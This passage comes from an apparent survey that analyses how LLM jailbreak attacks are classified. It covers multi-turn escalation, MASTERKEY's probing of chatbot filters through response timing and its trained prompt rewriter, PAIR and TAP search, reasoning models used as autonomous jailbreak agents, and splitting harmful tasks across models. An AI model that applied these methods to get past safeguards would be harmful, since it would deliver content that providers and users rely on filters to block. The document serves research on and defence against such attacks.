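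The full version lets the attacker run $K_t$ conversations in parallel at turn $t$ and share information between them, for a total of up to $\sum_{t=1}^{N} K_t$ queries. An attacker with a budget of five turns and four parallel conversations per turn can send twenty queries, so the turn budget alone doesn't measure how much access an attack had to the target.

Each history starts from a prior context $C_0$, which holds a system prompt or other initial material and can also hold fabricated dialogue. In Li and colleagues' multi-step prompt, the persona text and the invented acknowledgement belong to $C_0$, and the loop runs once. In their baseline, the loop runs twice if they collected a new reply to the persona text for each name. Their description would also fit reusing one reply for every name, in which case the persona text and the model's real reply would belong to $C_0$ too.

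The loop can also run only once, so the *SoK* needs a separate rule to decide which attacks are multi-turn. It includes attacks that send the target at least two queries and receive a reply to each, and attacks that coordinate several trajectories (lines of conversation) or sessions towards a jailbreak. It excludes single prompts that contain fabricated dialogues, single-turn requests that follow offline preparation, and studies of prompt injection or stored memory that have no explicit jailbreak outcome.

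An attack prepared offline still counts as multi-step if the attacker carries it out over several turns. According to Russinovich and colleagues, for example, the Contextual Interaction Attack uses one call to a model to write all the questions before the target receives any of them. The *SoK* still includes it as a multi-step attack. The rule therefore requires the target to answer each part in turn, but the attacker can follow a fixed script without adapting it to the answers.

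The search found 60 records, of which 45 were multi-turn methods under this rule. Two reviewers coded the 45 independently and agreed on 40 (89%). This is encouraging, but the figure isn't corrected for chance. It also covers only included attacks, so it provides little evidence of how often two coders would agree on whether to include a borderline one. Most disagreements were about whether a strategy update happened during the attack or in offline preparation, and whether an attack's branches counted as one coordinated search.

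### Applying the rule

Crescendo counts as multi-step because each question follows a real reply. *GRAF* also counts, and the collection includes it despite the edited history. Srivastav and Zhang's attack counts under the provision for coordinated sessions. SequentialBreak doesn't count, because all its preparation leads to one request. Li and colleagues' multi-step prompt doesn't count either, both because it has one query and because its dialogue is fabricated, and it isn't among the 45 methods. Their baseline would count if they collected a new first reply for each name.

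This result is a problem for Cui and colleagues' scheme because both published examples of multi-step jailbreaks are single-turn attacks under the *SoK*'s rule. The attack behind request contextualizing needs only one reply from the target, as does their example of external assistance. Under Cui and colleagues' definitions, the privacy attack fits better as one-step role-playing, because it sets up a persona and relies on a single prompt to achieve its aim.

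The rule is ambiguous in a few cases. PAIR satisfies its wording, which requires two queries with replies but doesn't require the target to remember the first exchange. The formal loop does require this, because the target reads $H_{t-1}$ before replying. PAIR is missing from the collection, perhaps because the reviewers followed the loop, or only because their search for multi-turn work didn't return it. A coder can settle such cases by checking whether the target could see any of its own earlier replies or whether the attacker combined outputs from several sessions, neither of which is true of PAIR.

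Li and colleagues' multiple-choice variant also fits the wording because it sends a second query based on earlier replies. But ChatGPT has disclosed the candidate addresses by then, and the extra query only helps the attacker choose one. If a correct address is among them, the loop would record success at the first turn. Repeated samples of one prompt shouldn't count as extra turns either, because testing any single-prompt attack twice would then make it multi-turn.

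The loop's history only grows, so it cannot fully represent Crescendo, which removes refused exchanges from the target's history but keeps them in the attacker's. An accurate record needs two histories, as in Russinovich and colleagues' algorithm. *MT-JailBench* (2026) similarly treats decisions about when to retry, change direction or stop as part of a multi-turn attack, and warns that a higher success rate may simply reflect a larger search budget.

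The table below applies the five counts to the main examples. The counts for Li and colleagues' prompts assume one sampled answer. The Crescendo row uses the run described earlier, with four accepted questions and two refused ones, and the PAIR row assumes twenty attempts. The preparation column lists the items counted, because another coder could divide the same work differently.

| Attack | Messages read before the last reply | Real replies in that conversation | Queries | Sessions | Stages of preparation | Multi-turn under the rule? |
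|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request for an email address | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Persona text with ChatGPT's real reply | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 (persona text) | Yes, if the first reply is new for each name |
| Persona text with a fabricated reply | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 (persona text, invented reply) | No |
| Crescendo | 7 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 1 (instructions for the attacker model) | Yes |
| SequentialBreak | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 (in the general procedure) | No |
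| PAIR | 1 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 1 (instructions for the attacker model) | Yes by the wording, no by the loop |
| Five sub-questions in separate sessions | 1 in each session | 1 in each session | Up to 7 | Up to 7 | 1 (definition of the three roles) | Yes, as coordinated sessions |

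## Sorting attacks that use outside help

Cui and colleagues cite only one attack for their external-assistance class. In *MASTERKEY*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to jailbreak ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, ChatGPT on GPT-4, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat. At the time, jailbreak prompts shared online worked fairly often on GPT-3.5 but almost never on Bard or Bing Chat. The OpenAI chatbots also told users which policy a refused request had broken, while the other two gave only a general refusal. Deng and colleagues therefore needed an indirect way to find out how Bard and Bing Chat blocked requests.

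### Inferring a filter from response times

Deng and colleagues borrowed an idea from SQL injection. Some websites vulnerable to this attack don't show the attacker what the database returns. The attacker can then insert a command that makes the database wait a few seconds if a certain condition is true, so a slow response reveals that it is. Deng and colleagues borrowed only the practice of reading information from delays, and the version published in 2024 describes the technique as "inspired by time-based SQL injection". They sent no database commands, so MASTERKEY isn't an SQL injection attack, although Cui and colleagues' wording could suggest that it is.

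The method works because a chatbot takes longer to write a longer reply. Deng and colleagues first confirmed this on all four chatbots, finding correlations of 0.47 to 0.84 between reply length and writing time. They then sent messages to Bard and Bing Chat that combined a harmless question with a forbidden one.

When the harmless question came first, refusals took about as long as answers to two harmless questions. A filter that checked prompts would have rejected the message at once, so the delay suggested that the filter checked the output. When the forbidden question came first, Bard stopped after 1.1 to 1.4 seconds, compared with 3.4 to 10.5 seconds for harmless messages. Bing Chat stopped after 4.4 to 4.9 seconds, compared with 10.1 to 20.2. The filter therefore seemed to check the text while the model was still writing. In a third test, when the reply stopped depended roughly on the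 position of a prohibited word, which suggested keyword matching.

The evidence against a prompt filter is weaker than the evidence for monitoring during generation. It rests on finding no significant difference in timing on average, but Bing Chat's shortest replies did show a significant difference (13.2 seconds against 10.1). In a separate check, both chatbots answered a question that contained suspicious words but had a harmless answer, which supports the conclusion that they don't filter prompts. Deng and colleagues call their description of the filters an approximation.

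### Training a model to rewrite prompts

Using these findings, Deng and colleagues wrote one prompt by hand that worked on all four chatbots. They added it to a collection of existing jailbreak prompts and asked ChatGPT to reword each prompt without changing its meaning. They then trained Vicuna 13B, an open model, on the original and reworded prompts. Vicuna first learned to continue jailbreak prompts, then to reword them.

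In the last stage of training, they tried out rewrites on the chatbots and scored each one by its successes:

$$\text{Reward}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{JailbreakSuccess}_i$$

Each term is 1 if the rewrite succeeded against target $i$ and 0 if it failed, so a rewrite that worked on many chatbots scored higher than one that worked on a single chatbot. Examples of good and bad rewrites then served as further training data.

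For the main test, the trained model wrote ten variants of each of 85 prompts. Deng and colleagues combined the 850 variants with 20 forbidden questions and sent them to the four chatbots, for 68,000 queries. They repeated the test with three untrained rewriters, which brought the total to 272,000 queries. The trained model's prompts succeeded in 21.58% of queries, compared with 7.33% for the original prompts. The table averages the results over four categories of forbidden question.

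| Who wrote the prompts | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Bard | Bing Chat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (the original prompts) | 21.1% | 7.2% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 7.3% |
| Vicuna without the training | 2.7% | 2.2% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.6% | 8.3% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4 | 32.7% | 9.8% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| MASTERKEY's trained model | 43.7% | 14.5% | 14.5% | 13.6% | 21.6% |

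All four rewriters count as external assistance, yet their average success rates range from 1.4% to 21.6%. Untrained Vicuna made the prompts much worse, partly because it sometimes followed an instruction inside a prompt instead of rewording it. The quality of the help therefore matters far more to an attack's success than whether another model helped at all.

The experiment also can't show how much the timing tests contributed. Deng and colleagues tested one version of their model without fine-tuning and another without the reward stage, and both did worse, but they didn't test a version built without the findings about the filters. Their success rates count any attempt to answer a forbidden question, accurate or not.

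They also report that 26.05% of the generated prompts succeeded at least once. This figure makes sense only as an average of the rates for each chatbot, because if just 26.05% of the prompts had ever worked on any chatbot, they couldn't have succeeded in 43.7% of the queries to GPT-3.5.

### What reached the chatbots

In MASTERKEY's main test, each chatbot received one finished prompt containing one forbidden question and answered once. This makes MASTERKEY a single-turn attack when attacks are classified by the number of real replies, regardless of how much work went into preparing the prompt.

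Cui and colleagues' example of external assistance is an instruction from earlier work by Deng and colleagues, who used it to have ChatGPT reword existing prompts to make training data. They reused the wording in the training examples, so the finished rewriter learned to respond to the same instruction. In both uses, the instruction goes to the helper, and the chatbot under attack never sees it. ChatGPT is the helper in the first use but is also one of the targets, so someone classifying the attack can't tell a model's role from its name alone.

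MASTERKEY can look adaptive if its training counts as part of the attack, because the chatbots' replies to thousands of earlier attempts were used in the reward stage and shaped what the rewriter later produced. Once the rewriter is finished, though, the attacker can send a prompt without waiting to see how the target responds, so in that sense the training is offline preparation. A coder who includes the training will count far more queries than one who starts at the first prompt sent for a particular request.

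### Help before the attack

The simplest way to use a helper is to have it write the input in advance. It might reword one prompt, as MASTERKEY's model does, or produce hundreds for the attacker to choose from. The target receives only a finished prompt, so the attack has one step, just as it would if a person had written the same words.

A helper can also write a whole conversation's questions in advance. *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes one such attack, ActorAttack. (This is Songze Li's group, not the group behind the privacy attack on ChatGPT.) ActorAttack breaks a harmful goal into a chain of smaller questions and, according to the paper, mostly fixes the chain before the conversation begins. The target answers each question and can see its own earlier answers, so the attack is multi-step. The helper does the same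 kind of work as MASTERKEY's rewriter, at the same stage, but the two attacks differ in their number of turns.

Attackers can also prepare by probing a target's defences. In MASTERKEY's timing tests, researchers sent the chatbots questions designed to produce a measurable delay. These queries gather information for a later attack, which may have one turn or many. The researchers timed the replies themselves, without an outside model. If the definition of external assistance requires help from "external interfaces or models", the probing stage doesn't meet it, though the rewriting stage does. Cui and colleagues make probing look like the core of external assistance by beginning their account of MASTERKEY with it.

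### Help during the attack

Other helpers work during the attack. In PAIR, for example, an attacker model revises its prompt after every reply and sends each version in a fresh session. A judge model scores each reply, and the attacker model uses the reply and its score to work out what went wrong.

TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) extends this procedure by searching over many versions of a prompt at once. In each round, the attacker model writes several revisions of each current prompt. An evaluator model discards revisions that have drifted from the original goal, and the rest go to the target. The evaluator then scores the target's replies, and the program keeps the most promising prompts for the next round.

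Suppose a round begins with five prompts and the attacker model writes three revisions of each. If the evaluator discards five of the fifteen, the target receives ten. After four such rounds, the attacker model has seen a long and informative history, but the target has answered 40 prompts in separate conversations, each with no record of the others.

This difference can be written in the notation of the multi-turn loop, where $T$ is the goal, $H_{t-1}$ the history, $q_t$ the new query and $r_t$ the reply. In PAIR the attacker's query depends on the history and the target's reply doesn't:

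$$q_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid T, H_{t-1}), \qquad r_t \sim V(\cdot \mid q_t)$$

A conversation fixed in advance has the opposite pattern. Its queries depend only on the goal, while each reply depends on everything said before:

$$q_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid T), \qquad r_t \sim V(\cdot \mid q_t, H_{t-1})$$

Online adaptation and conversation can each occur without the other. MASTERKEY's finished prompts involve neither. Automated Crescendo involves both, because its attacker model reads each reply before writing the next question and the target remembers the conversation.

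Tempest, from 2025, uses a model to search a tree, as TAP does. The *SoK* on multi-turn jailbreaks describes it as a breadth-first search that passes signs of partial compliance from one branch to others. Each branch is a real conversation in which the target can see its earlier replies, whereas a branch in TAP's tree is a history of revisions that only the attacker sees.

### Reasoning models as attackers

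In recent attacks, the helper does much more of the planning. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers, and it can make a plan, interpret a refusal and change the plan. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, gave four such models instructions at the start and then let them talk to nine target models without further supervision. On a set of 70 harmful requests, they report an overall success rate of 97.14% across the 36 combinations of attacker and target. This pooled figure doesn't show how well any one attacker did against any one target.

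The attacks in those experiments are multi-step because the targets saw a continuing conversation. The same reasoning models could also run PAIR, but each attempt would then be a one-turn exchange.

Mastermind, an attack that Songze Li and colleagues introduced in January 2026, divides the work among several helpers. One plans the overall course of the conversation, another writes the individual messages, and a third monitors the exchange and can order a change of tactics. The attack must build on the target's real replies rather than fabricated dialogue, though the attacker can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different message. Li and colleagues tested Mastermind on models including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and report substantially higher success rates than earlier attacks.

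Before attacking the real target, Mastermind also uses a helper offline to extract general strategies from successful attacks on a practice model. A search program later recombines these strategies into new plans. Recording Mastermind only as an attack "with external assistance" would leave out when the help occurs and what each part does, which readers would need to know to compare it with MASTERKEY.

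### Help with the task itself

The helpers described so far work on the inputs, but a helper can also produce part of the harmful result. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies attackers who split a task between two models, giving the difficult but harmless parts to a capable model with strong safeguards and the easy but malicious parts to a weaker model with few safeguards.

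Researchers tested two ways of dividing a harmful task between a weaker model and a more capable one. In the first, a person splits the task into parts. In the second, the weaker model proposes harmless tasks related to the harmful one, the capable model solves them, and the weaker model uses the solutions as examples when it attempts the original task. The combinations produced vulnerable code, explicit images, hacking scripts and manipulative tweets at much higher rates than either model did alone.

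This arrangement reverses the usual roles. In MASTERKEY, an outside model helps the attacker get forbidden output from the guarded model. Here the guarded model helps the attacker get forbidden output from somewhere else, and it may have answered only questions that it was right to answer. In that case, if a jailbreak means getting a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent, the guarded model hasn't been jailbroken, and this misuse may not belong in a classification of jailbreaks.

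Later attacks, including Srivastav and Zhang's, split a task and send the parts to models that each answer without seeing the whole. The *SoK* describes two more. *Prompt, Divide, and Conquer* (2025) splits a programming task into high-level functions and assembles the answers into one program. *Context-Fractured Decomposition Attacks on Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) passes the pieces through files and other artefacts that an agent creates with its tools. The *SoK* classifies the last attack's mechanism as a pipeline of tools, so the helper that assembles the pieces needn't be a language model.

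An attacker can also split a task within one conversation. Imposter.AI and Jigsaw Puzzles, two other attacks in the same collection, divide a harmful objective into questions this way, and the *SoK* codes both as fixed templates with a single line of dialogue. When the pieces go to separate sessions, the attack is multi-step because someone coordinates them. If an attacker needs the guarded model for only one harmless piece, that model answers once, so its side of the exchange isn't multi-step.

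The table sets out these roles and what the target sees in each case.

| What the helper does | What the target sees | One-step or multi-step |
|---|---|---|
| Writes or rewrites one prompt in advance | One finished prompt | One-step |
| Writes a series of questions in advance | A conversation that follows a script | Multi-step |
| Revises a prompt after each reply, in new sessions | Separate prompts with no shared history | One-step each time, with many queries |
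| Chooses the next message in a continuing conversation | A conversation that includes its own replies | Multi-step |
| Probes the defences | Test questions | Depends on the attack that follows |
| Answers or recombines parts of the task | Harmless-looking questions | Multi-step if the attacker coordinates several exchanges, one-step if there is only one |

### How papers file the same attacks

Researchers disagree about where these attacks belong, mostly over PAIR and TAP. In the Mastermind paper, Songze Li and colleagues classify PAIR as a single-turn attack, even though they mention that it interacts with the target continuously. They put it in a subgroup of methods that use another language model to write prompts. The subgroup also includes tree-based searches with branching and pruning, a description that fits TAP.

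The classification isn't entirely consistent. Its multi-turn group includes many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a prompt with a large number of fabricated dialogues. It seems to classify PAIR by whether the target retains earlier exchanges, but many-shot jailbreaking by what its transcript looks like. By the first criterion, many-shot jailbreaking would also be single-turn.

The *SoK* on robustness, from May 2026, avoids the choice by putting PAIR and TAP in a class of "LLM-based" attacks and Crescendo and Tempest in a separate class of multi-round attacks. It classifies each attack by its dominant mechanism. This works well for PAIR, where the attacker model does nearly everything, but less well for an attack such as Mastermind. Mastermind depends on helper models and on conversation to a similar degree, so a coder would have to rank the two.

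The *SoK* on multi-turn jailbreaks, from August 2026, contradicts itself about TAP. In its introduction, it cites TAP among automated search techniques and says much of this earlier work treats the individual prompt as the unit of attack. In its section on branching attacks, it calls TAP the "canonical tree-search case" of a multi-turn category. But TAP is missing from both the appendix that classifies all 45 multi-turn methods and the branching attacks in the table of representative examples.

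The reviewers knew of TAP, since the text discusses it and "tree search" was one of their search terms, so something else explains its omission. It may have failed the inclusion rule, or the reviewers may have used it only to illustrate branching. The rule admits attacks that coordinate several trajectories, which seems to include TAP, but the formal loop excludes TAP for the same reason it excludes PAIR. The appendix is therefore easier to defend than the prose. Anyone citing the *SoK* as evidence that TAP is multi-turn would need to cite the sentence about tree search and mention that the coding doesn't support it.

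It treats MASTERKEY similarly. The introduction cites MASTERKEY, GOAT and GALA as examples of adaptive attacker agents in multi-turn jailbreaking, and a later passage cites MASTERKEY again when defining attacks that escalate through dialogue. Unlike GOAT and GALA, which converse with their targets, MASTERKEY sends single prompts after offline preparation. The inclusion rule explicitly excludes such attacks, so the appendix doesn't list MASTERKEY.

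Researchers who agree that an attack is multi-turn can still disagree about when the help occurs. Songze Li and colleagues put ActorAttack among methods that don't adapt to the target's replies, while the *SoK* lists it under adaptive optimisation. The *SoK*'s two reviewers initially disagreed on only five of the 45 methods, but one of the main points of disagreement was whether a change of strategy happened online or offline.

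### Whether "step" could mean a step of construction

The best defence of Cui and colleagues' class is that a step needn't involve the target. Their table supports this reading by printing the external-assistance example in three parts: an instruction to the outside model, that model's answer, and the finished prompt for the target. If any exchange with a model counts as a step, the example has two steps, one with each model, and external assistance belongs in the multi-step family. It would then differ from request contextualizing, whose steps are taken with the target, by including a step taken with another model.

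This reading has some practical value because an attack can fail at each stage of its construction. A defender who considers only the final prompt will miss chances to stop the attack earlier. For instance, when Deng and colleagues asked ChatGPT to reword jailbreak prompts, OpenAI could in principle have noticed and blocked those requests. A weaker model would then have had to reword the prompts used against the other chatbots.

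Machine-optimised suffixes are the main difficulty in sorting these attacks. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that searches for a string of tokens to append to a harmful request. The program starts with an arbitrary string and uses a model's gradients to find replacement tokens that would make the model more likely to begin its reply by complying. It tests a batch of these replacements, keeps the best one and repeats the process many times. The target then receives a single prompt with an odd-looking ending.

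If the steps used to construct an attack count, the suffix attack has hundreds, yet Cui and colleagues cite the suffix paper under one-step jailbreaks. The citation is weak evidence of what they intended, because it appears in a block of seven references that also includes work on extracting training data from GPT-2, which has little to do with jailbreaks. Still, it is the survey's only indication of where such suffixes belong, and it suggests that construction steps don't count.

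The suffix attack meets the definition of external assistance as well as MASTERKEY does, even if that definition requires help from an outside model and excludes mere calculation such as gradient search. Attackers often can't see the gradients of the system they want to attack, so they optimise the suffix on open models and then send it to a closed one, hoping it will transfer. Those open models are outside models that help to build the prompt.

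A narrower rule would count only help from a model that writes text for the attacker. Suffix searches would then stay in the one-step family and MASTERKEY in the multi-step family. In their experiment, Deng and colleagues compared prompts written by people with prompts rewritten by a model, and sent both kinds to the same chatbots in the same way. Under the narrower rule, the 7.33% would be a success rate for one-step attacks and the 21.58% a success rate for multi-step attacks. A reader could then conclude that multi-step attacks work about three times as often, even though no chatbot in the experiment had a conversation.

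The rule also makes an attack's class depend on facts that may be impossible to recover. Two people could send the same prompt when one wrote it alone and the other asked a chatbot to improve it. The provider would log the same request for both, but the attacks would belong to different classes. Prompts that circulate online are even harder to classify, because many people have copied and edited them and nobody may know whether a model was involved.

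These objections show that a prompt's history is a poor way to decide how many steps the attack itself had. Someone estimating the resources an attack requires, or how quickly an attacker could produce new versions, still needs that history.

### Recording help separately

If help and step count were really one property, some combinations of them shouldn't exist. All four do.

| | The target answers once | The target answers several times in one conversation |
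|---|---|---|
| No outside model | A role-play prompt that a person writes | A conversation that a person conducts |
| Help from an outside model | MASTERKEY's rewritten prompts | Automated Crescendo, Mastermind |

MHJ, a set of jailbreaks from 2024, is a clear example of a multi-turn attack without outside help. The *SoK* codes its mechanism as "Human" because human testers conducted the conversations. For 31 of the 45 multi-turn methods in the collection, however, the *SoK* lists a language model or a set of agents as the mechanism. Multi-turn attacks and outside help often go together, at least in published research. The obvious reason is that a model can conduct thousands of conversations more cheaply than people can, but the association doesn't make one property a subtype of the other.

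Counts such as 31 of 45 also depend on what the coders counted as help. Six entries list only "Template" as their mechanism, which the *SoK* defines as a fixed workflow with no change of strategy during the attack. The label covers only the attack itself, so a model may still have helped prepare it. One of the six is CFA, which Songze Li and colleagues describe as using language models to generate its misleading contexts.

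Treating outside help as a separate attribute solves the problem of where to put MASTERKEY, because classifying an attack no longer requires deciding which of its features is dominant. MASTERKEY is a one-step attack with prompts that an outside model wrote offline. PAIR is a series of one-turn attempts in which an outside model adapts the prompt online. Crescendo is multi-turn whether a person or a program conducts it, which agrees with the common-sense view that both versions are the same attack.

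The attribute also matters for experiments, because if one multi-turn attack uses a strong attacker model and another uses a weak one, a difference in their success rates could come from the models. The *SoK* controls for this in its own tests by using DeepSeek-V3 wherever an attack needs an auxiliary model. MASTERKEY's results suggest the effect can be large. When GPT-4 and untrained Vicuna were given the same 85 prompts and the same instruction to reword them, GPT-4's versions had success rates eight times higher.

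A separate attribute for outside help requires coders to make another judgement, and the disagreements over online and offline work suggest that they won't always make it the same way. Often they will also have no evidence, because a provider's logs contain what reached the target but not how the attacker produced it, so the correct entry for many real incidents would be "unknown". In Cui and colleagues' scheme, that missing fact can change the attack's family, whereas with a separate attribute the coder can still count the turns.

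## Attacks that fit more than one class

Recording outside help separately makes it clear where MASTERKEY belongs, but attackers also combine several ways of changing the request itself. Cui and colleagues' examples of request contextualizing and integration both include role-play, and the prompt that Deng and colleagues wrote by hand to demonstrate MASTERKEY combines role-play with obfuscation. The scheme has no rule for such cases, so two coders could sort the same attacks and report different totals for most of its subclasses.

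Some later taxonomies give a combined attack a single label for its most important technique, and others allow several labels. One describes each attack as a list of parts, and another has a separate class for combined attacks.

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) describes ReNeLLM as an attack that rewords a harmful request, for example by paraphrasing it or changing the word order, and then embeds the result in a ready-made scenario. In Cui and colleagues' scheme, the rewording fits obfuscation, while the scenario fits role-playing or integration, depending on whether it gives the model a part to play. The attack is clearly single-turn, because the target model receives one finished prompt.

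### One label for the dominant mechanism

In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, version 0.7 of the MLCommons jailbreak project, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) require every attack to have exactly one label. They warn that when categories overlap, coders can't label attacks consistently and success rates for each category become hard to interpret. They also criticise taxonomies like that of Cui and colleagues for grouping attacks by system component, which puts jailbreak prompts beside poisoned training data.

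Their taxonomy covers only single-prompt attacks. It has four families, which divide into eight categories and then into seventeen "leaves", the most specific classes.

| Family | What the attacker does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Changes the wording or spelling but keeps the meaning | Typos, synonyms, paraphrases |
| Encoding abuse | Hides the request in another representation or a rigid format | Base64, invisible characters, JSON wrappers |
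| Overt carriers | Openly tells the model to set its rules aside, or gives it a persona | Override commands, role-play templates |
| Composition and ordering | Arranges harmful and harmless material within the prompt | Benign framing, fragments for the model to recombine |

Each branching point uses a single criterion, which the developers write down as an "axis sentence". The perturbation family, for example, first splits by purpose. Plain perturbations are manual edits to a single prompt, either to individual characters or to words and phrases. Transfer perturbations are meant for reuse on many prompts, and are either trigger strings found by automated search or paraphrases that work across models.

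A coder classifies an attack by its dominant way of manipulating the prompt, ignoring the topic and the outcome. If an attack fits two leaves, the developers first tighten the definitions. If that fails, they split or merge classes and then reclassify every attack in their collection. They stop when each attack fits exactly one leaf, each leaf has at least one real example and no two leaves describe the same mechanism. Later versions can add leaves for new techniques, but shouldn't move attacks already classified.

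This helps a benchmark because the totals add up, testers can sample evenly from the classes, and the success rate for one leaf stays comparable across releases.

Maple and colleagues say that membership should depend only on observable properties of the prompt, but one of their splits, between plain and transfer perturbations, depends on how and why someone wrote it. Identical paraphrases could therefore belong to different leaves. Cui and colleagues' external-assistance class has the same defect.

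The dominant mechanism is also hard to establish. Maple and colleagues define the primary mechanism as the one that gets unsafe intent past the model's guardrails, so identifying it requires knowing what caused the attack to succeed. Someone classifying a ReNeLLM prompt can see that it contains both a paraphrase and a scenario, but can't tell from the text which one defeats the safeguards. To find out, they would have to remove each in turn and resend the prompt.

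A coder would put ReNeLLM under composition and ordering if they judged the scenario dominant, or under perturbation if they judged the rewording dominant, and either label would leave out the other technique. If neither is clearly dominant, the taxonomy doesn't cover the attack, because Maple and colleagues reserve such prompts for a future version. This exclusion makes the one-leaf rule easier to satisfy, since the attacks most likely to break it are out of scope. A test suite built from the taxonomy could also omit combined attacks, even if attackers use them often.

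### Several labels for one attack

*Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao et al.) classifies attacks separately by technique and by intent. It groups techniques by the level of language they exploit. Orthographic techniques change the script or encoding, and lexical techniques rely on particular words or strings. Morpho-syntactic techniques use the structure of a sentence, for example by leaving it unfinished so that the model completes it. Semantic techniques work through the meaning of an instruction. Pragmatic techniques, such as persuasion and role-play, work through context.

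The intent axis has three values: leaking information, producing content that violates the developer's aims, and making the system perform its task badly. Rao and colleagues also use these values to record an attack's result, because an attack can succeed in an unintended way. For example, someone trying to extract a hidden prompt might instead cause the system to stop answering.

These axes capture details of Li and colleagues' attack on ChatGPT that a single label such as "request contextualizing" omits. The technique is pragmatic because the prompt relies on a persona, and the intent is to leak information. When ChatGPT invented an address, the attacker had got it to comply but hadn't obtained the real address.

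ReNeLLM is harder to classify. Its scenario is pragmatic and its changed word order is morpho-syntactic, but its paraphrase has no obvious level. The paraphrase isn't clearly lexical, because lexical techniques depend on the presence of specific words and a paraphrase may work by avoiding them. The attack's intent depends on the request, so it can vary between uses.

Even when an attack can have several labels, classifying it still requires judging which features are dominant. Rao and colleagues note that even an encoded request depends on its meaning, so they call an attack semantic only when meaning plays the most important part. When they apply their levels to another paper's list of techniques, poems and style injection appear under both orthographic and pragmatic. They don't explain whether these double labels are deliberate.

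*Guarding the Guardrails* can assign several labels to a single real conversation. Its taxonomy has seven families: impersonation and fictional scenarios, privilege escalation, persuasion, cognitive overload, encoding and obfuscation, conflicting goals, and data poisoning. The researchers asked 48 master's students to attack Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English model, in two-hour sessions. They collected 1,364 conversations, averaging 2.95 adversarial prompts each, and labelled every conversation by hand with the techniques it contained.

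This taxonomy covers both parts of ReNeLLM. The obfuscation family explicitly includes paraphrasing and reordering, and the scenario belongs with impersonation and fiction. But the labels apply to whole conversations, so two labels could mean that someone combined two techniques in one prompt or that they switched to a second technique after the first failed. A defence that examines prompts individually would face a mixture only in the first case.

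Taxonomies can also assign the same technique to very different classes. Cui and colleagues classify payload splitting, in which the model reassembles a divided request, as integration, while Rao and colleagues classify it as orthographic. *Guarding the Guardrails* puts it under cognitive overload, and Maple and colleagues put the recombination of fragments under composition and ordering. A claim that "obfuscation attacks" became more common could therefore depend on the coder's taxonomy.

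### Four dimensions for multi-turn attacks

The *SoK* on multi-turn jailbreaks also allows several labels, but they describe how an attacker organises a whole attack instead of how they word a prompt. It has four dimensions:

- **Dialogue escalation:** the attacker uses earlier turns to make a later request seem acceptable.
- **Strategy refinement:** the attacker plans or revises a route towards a fixed goal.
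- **Trajectory branching:** the attacker explores several related conversations and uses what happens in some to guide others.
- **Session splitting:** the attacker divides the goal among isolated sessions and combines the answers outside them.

Each dimension corresponds to a part of the formal loop described earlier. Dialogue escalation mainly changes the content of the queries $q_t$, and strategy refinement mainly changes the strategy $\sigma_t$. Branching creates several histories instead of one, and session splitting divides the goal $T$.

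An attack gets a label only if the dimension it refers to plays a substantial part in how the attack works. For instance, generating several candidate prompts counts as branching only if the attacker uses information from multiple trajectories to decide what to do next. Crescendo is labeled as dialogue escalation and strategy refinement. *Prompt, Divide, and Conquer*, which splits a programming task, has both of those labels and a third for session splitting.

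Of the 45 methods in this collection, 33 have more than one label, including 23 that combine only escalation and refinement. Allowing only one label per method would therefore discard information about those 33. But because methods can have several labels, the class counts add up to 83 rather than 45. Dividing the number of escalation attacks by the total number of labels would therefore not give the share of methods that use escalation.

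The name "strategy refinement" can mislead a coder because the category includes attacks that never refine anything. The *SoK* gives it a fixed-strategy subtype, in which a person writes the entire sequence in advance and the attacker follows it regardless of the replies. MRCJ, an attack of this subtype that asks increasingly harmful questions, is labelled as both escalation and refinement. FITD, named after the "foot in the door" sales technique, also moves from safe topics to sensitive ones but is labelled only as escalation. The refinement label therefore doesn't reliably show whether an attack adapts to the target, but the separate entry for the attack's mechanism does.

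ReNeLLM receives no label here because it uses a single prompt. Maple and colleagues' taxonomy likewise excludes Crescendo because it is a multi-turn attack. If an attacker escalates gradually over a conversation and then encodes the last request in Base64, Maple and colleagues' taxonomy excludes the whole attack, while the *SoK*'s dimensions cover the escalation but have no label for the encoding.

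### A list of parts

Another solution is to classify the techniques used in an attack instead of the attack as a whole. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Security Leaderboard* that attackers usually combine several techniques in one jailbreak. Their leaderboard, from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares how well companies' safeguards resist such combinations. They call each technique a primitive and a combination of primitives a composite. Once the tester has fixed the details, such as the persona or file format, the result is a variant, which they can run and score.

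| Type of primitive | Number | Role in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Core strategy | 23 | Carries the harmful request and can work as an attack alone |
| Augmentation | 21 | Supports the request, for example with a persona, false authority or fabricated dialogue |
| Transform | 17 | Changes the form of the content, for example by encoding it or turning text into an image |
| Follow-up | 6 | Sends a fixed message after the model's first reply |

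Testers can combine these 67 primitives in about six billion ways ($23 \times 2^{21} \times 18 \times 7$) if they choose one core strategy, switch each of the 21 augmentations on or off, and add at most one transform and one follow-up. Not all of these combinations are valid, but Timm and colleagues still count more than 100 million candidates. A list of 67 primitives is manageable, but a taxonomy with a separate class for each combination would be too large to use.

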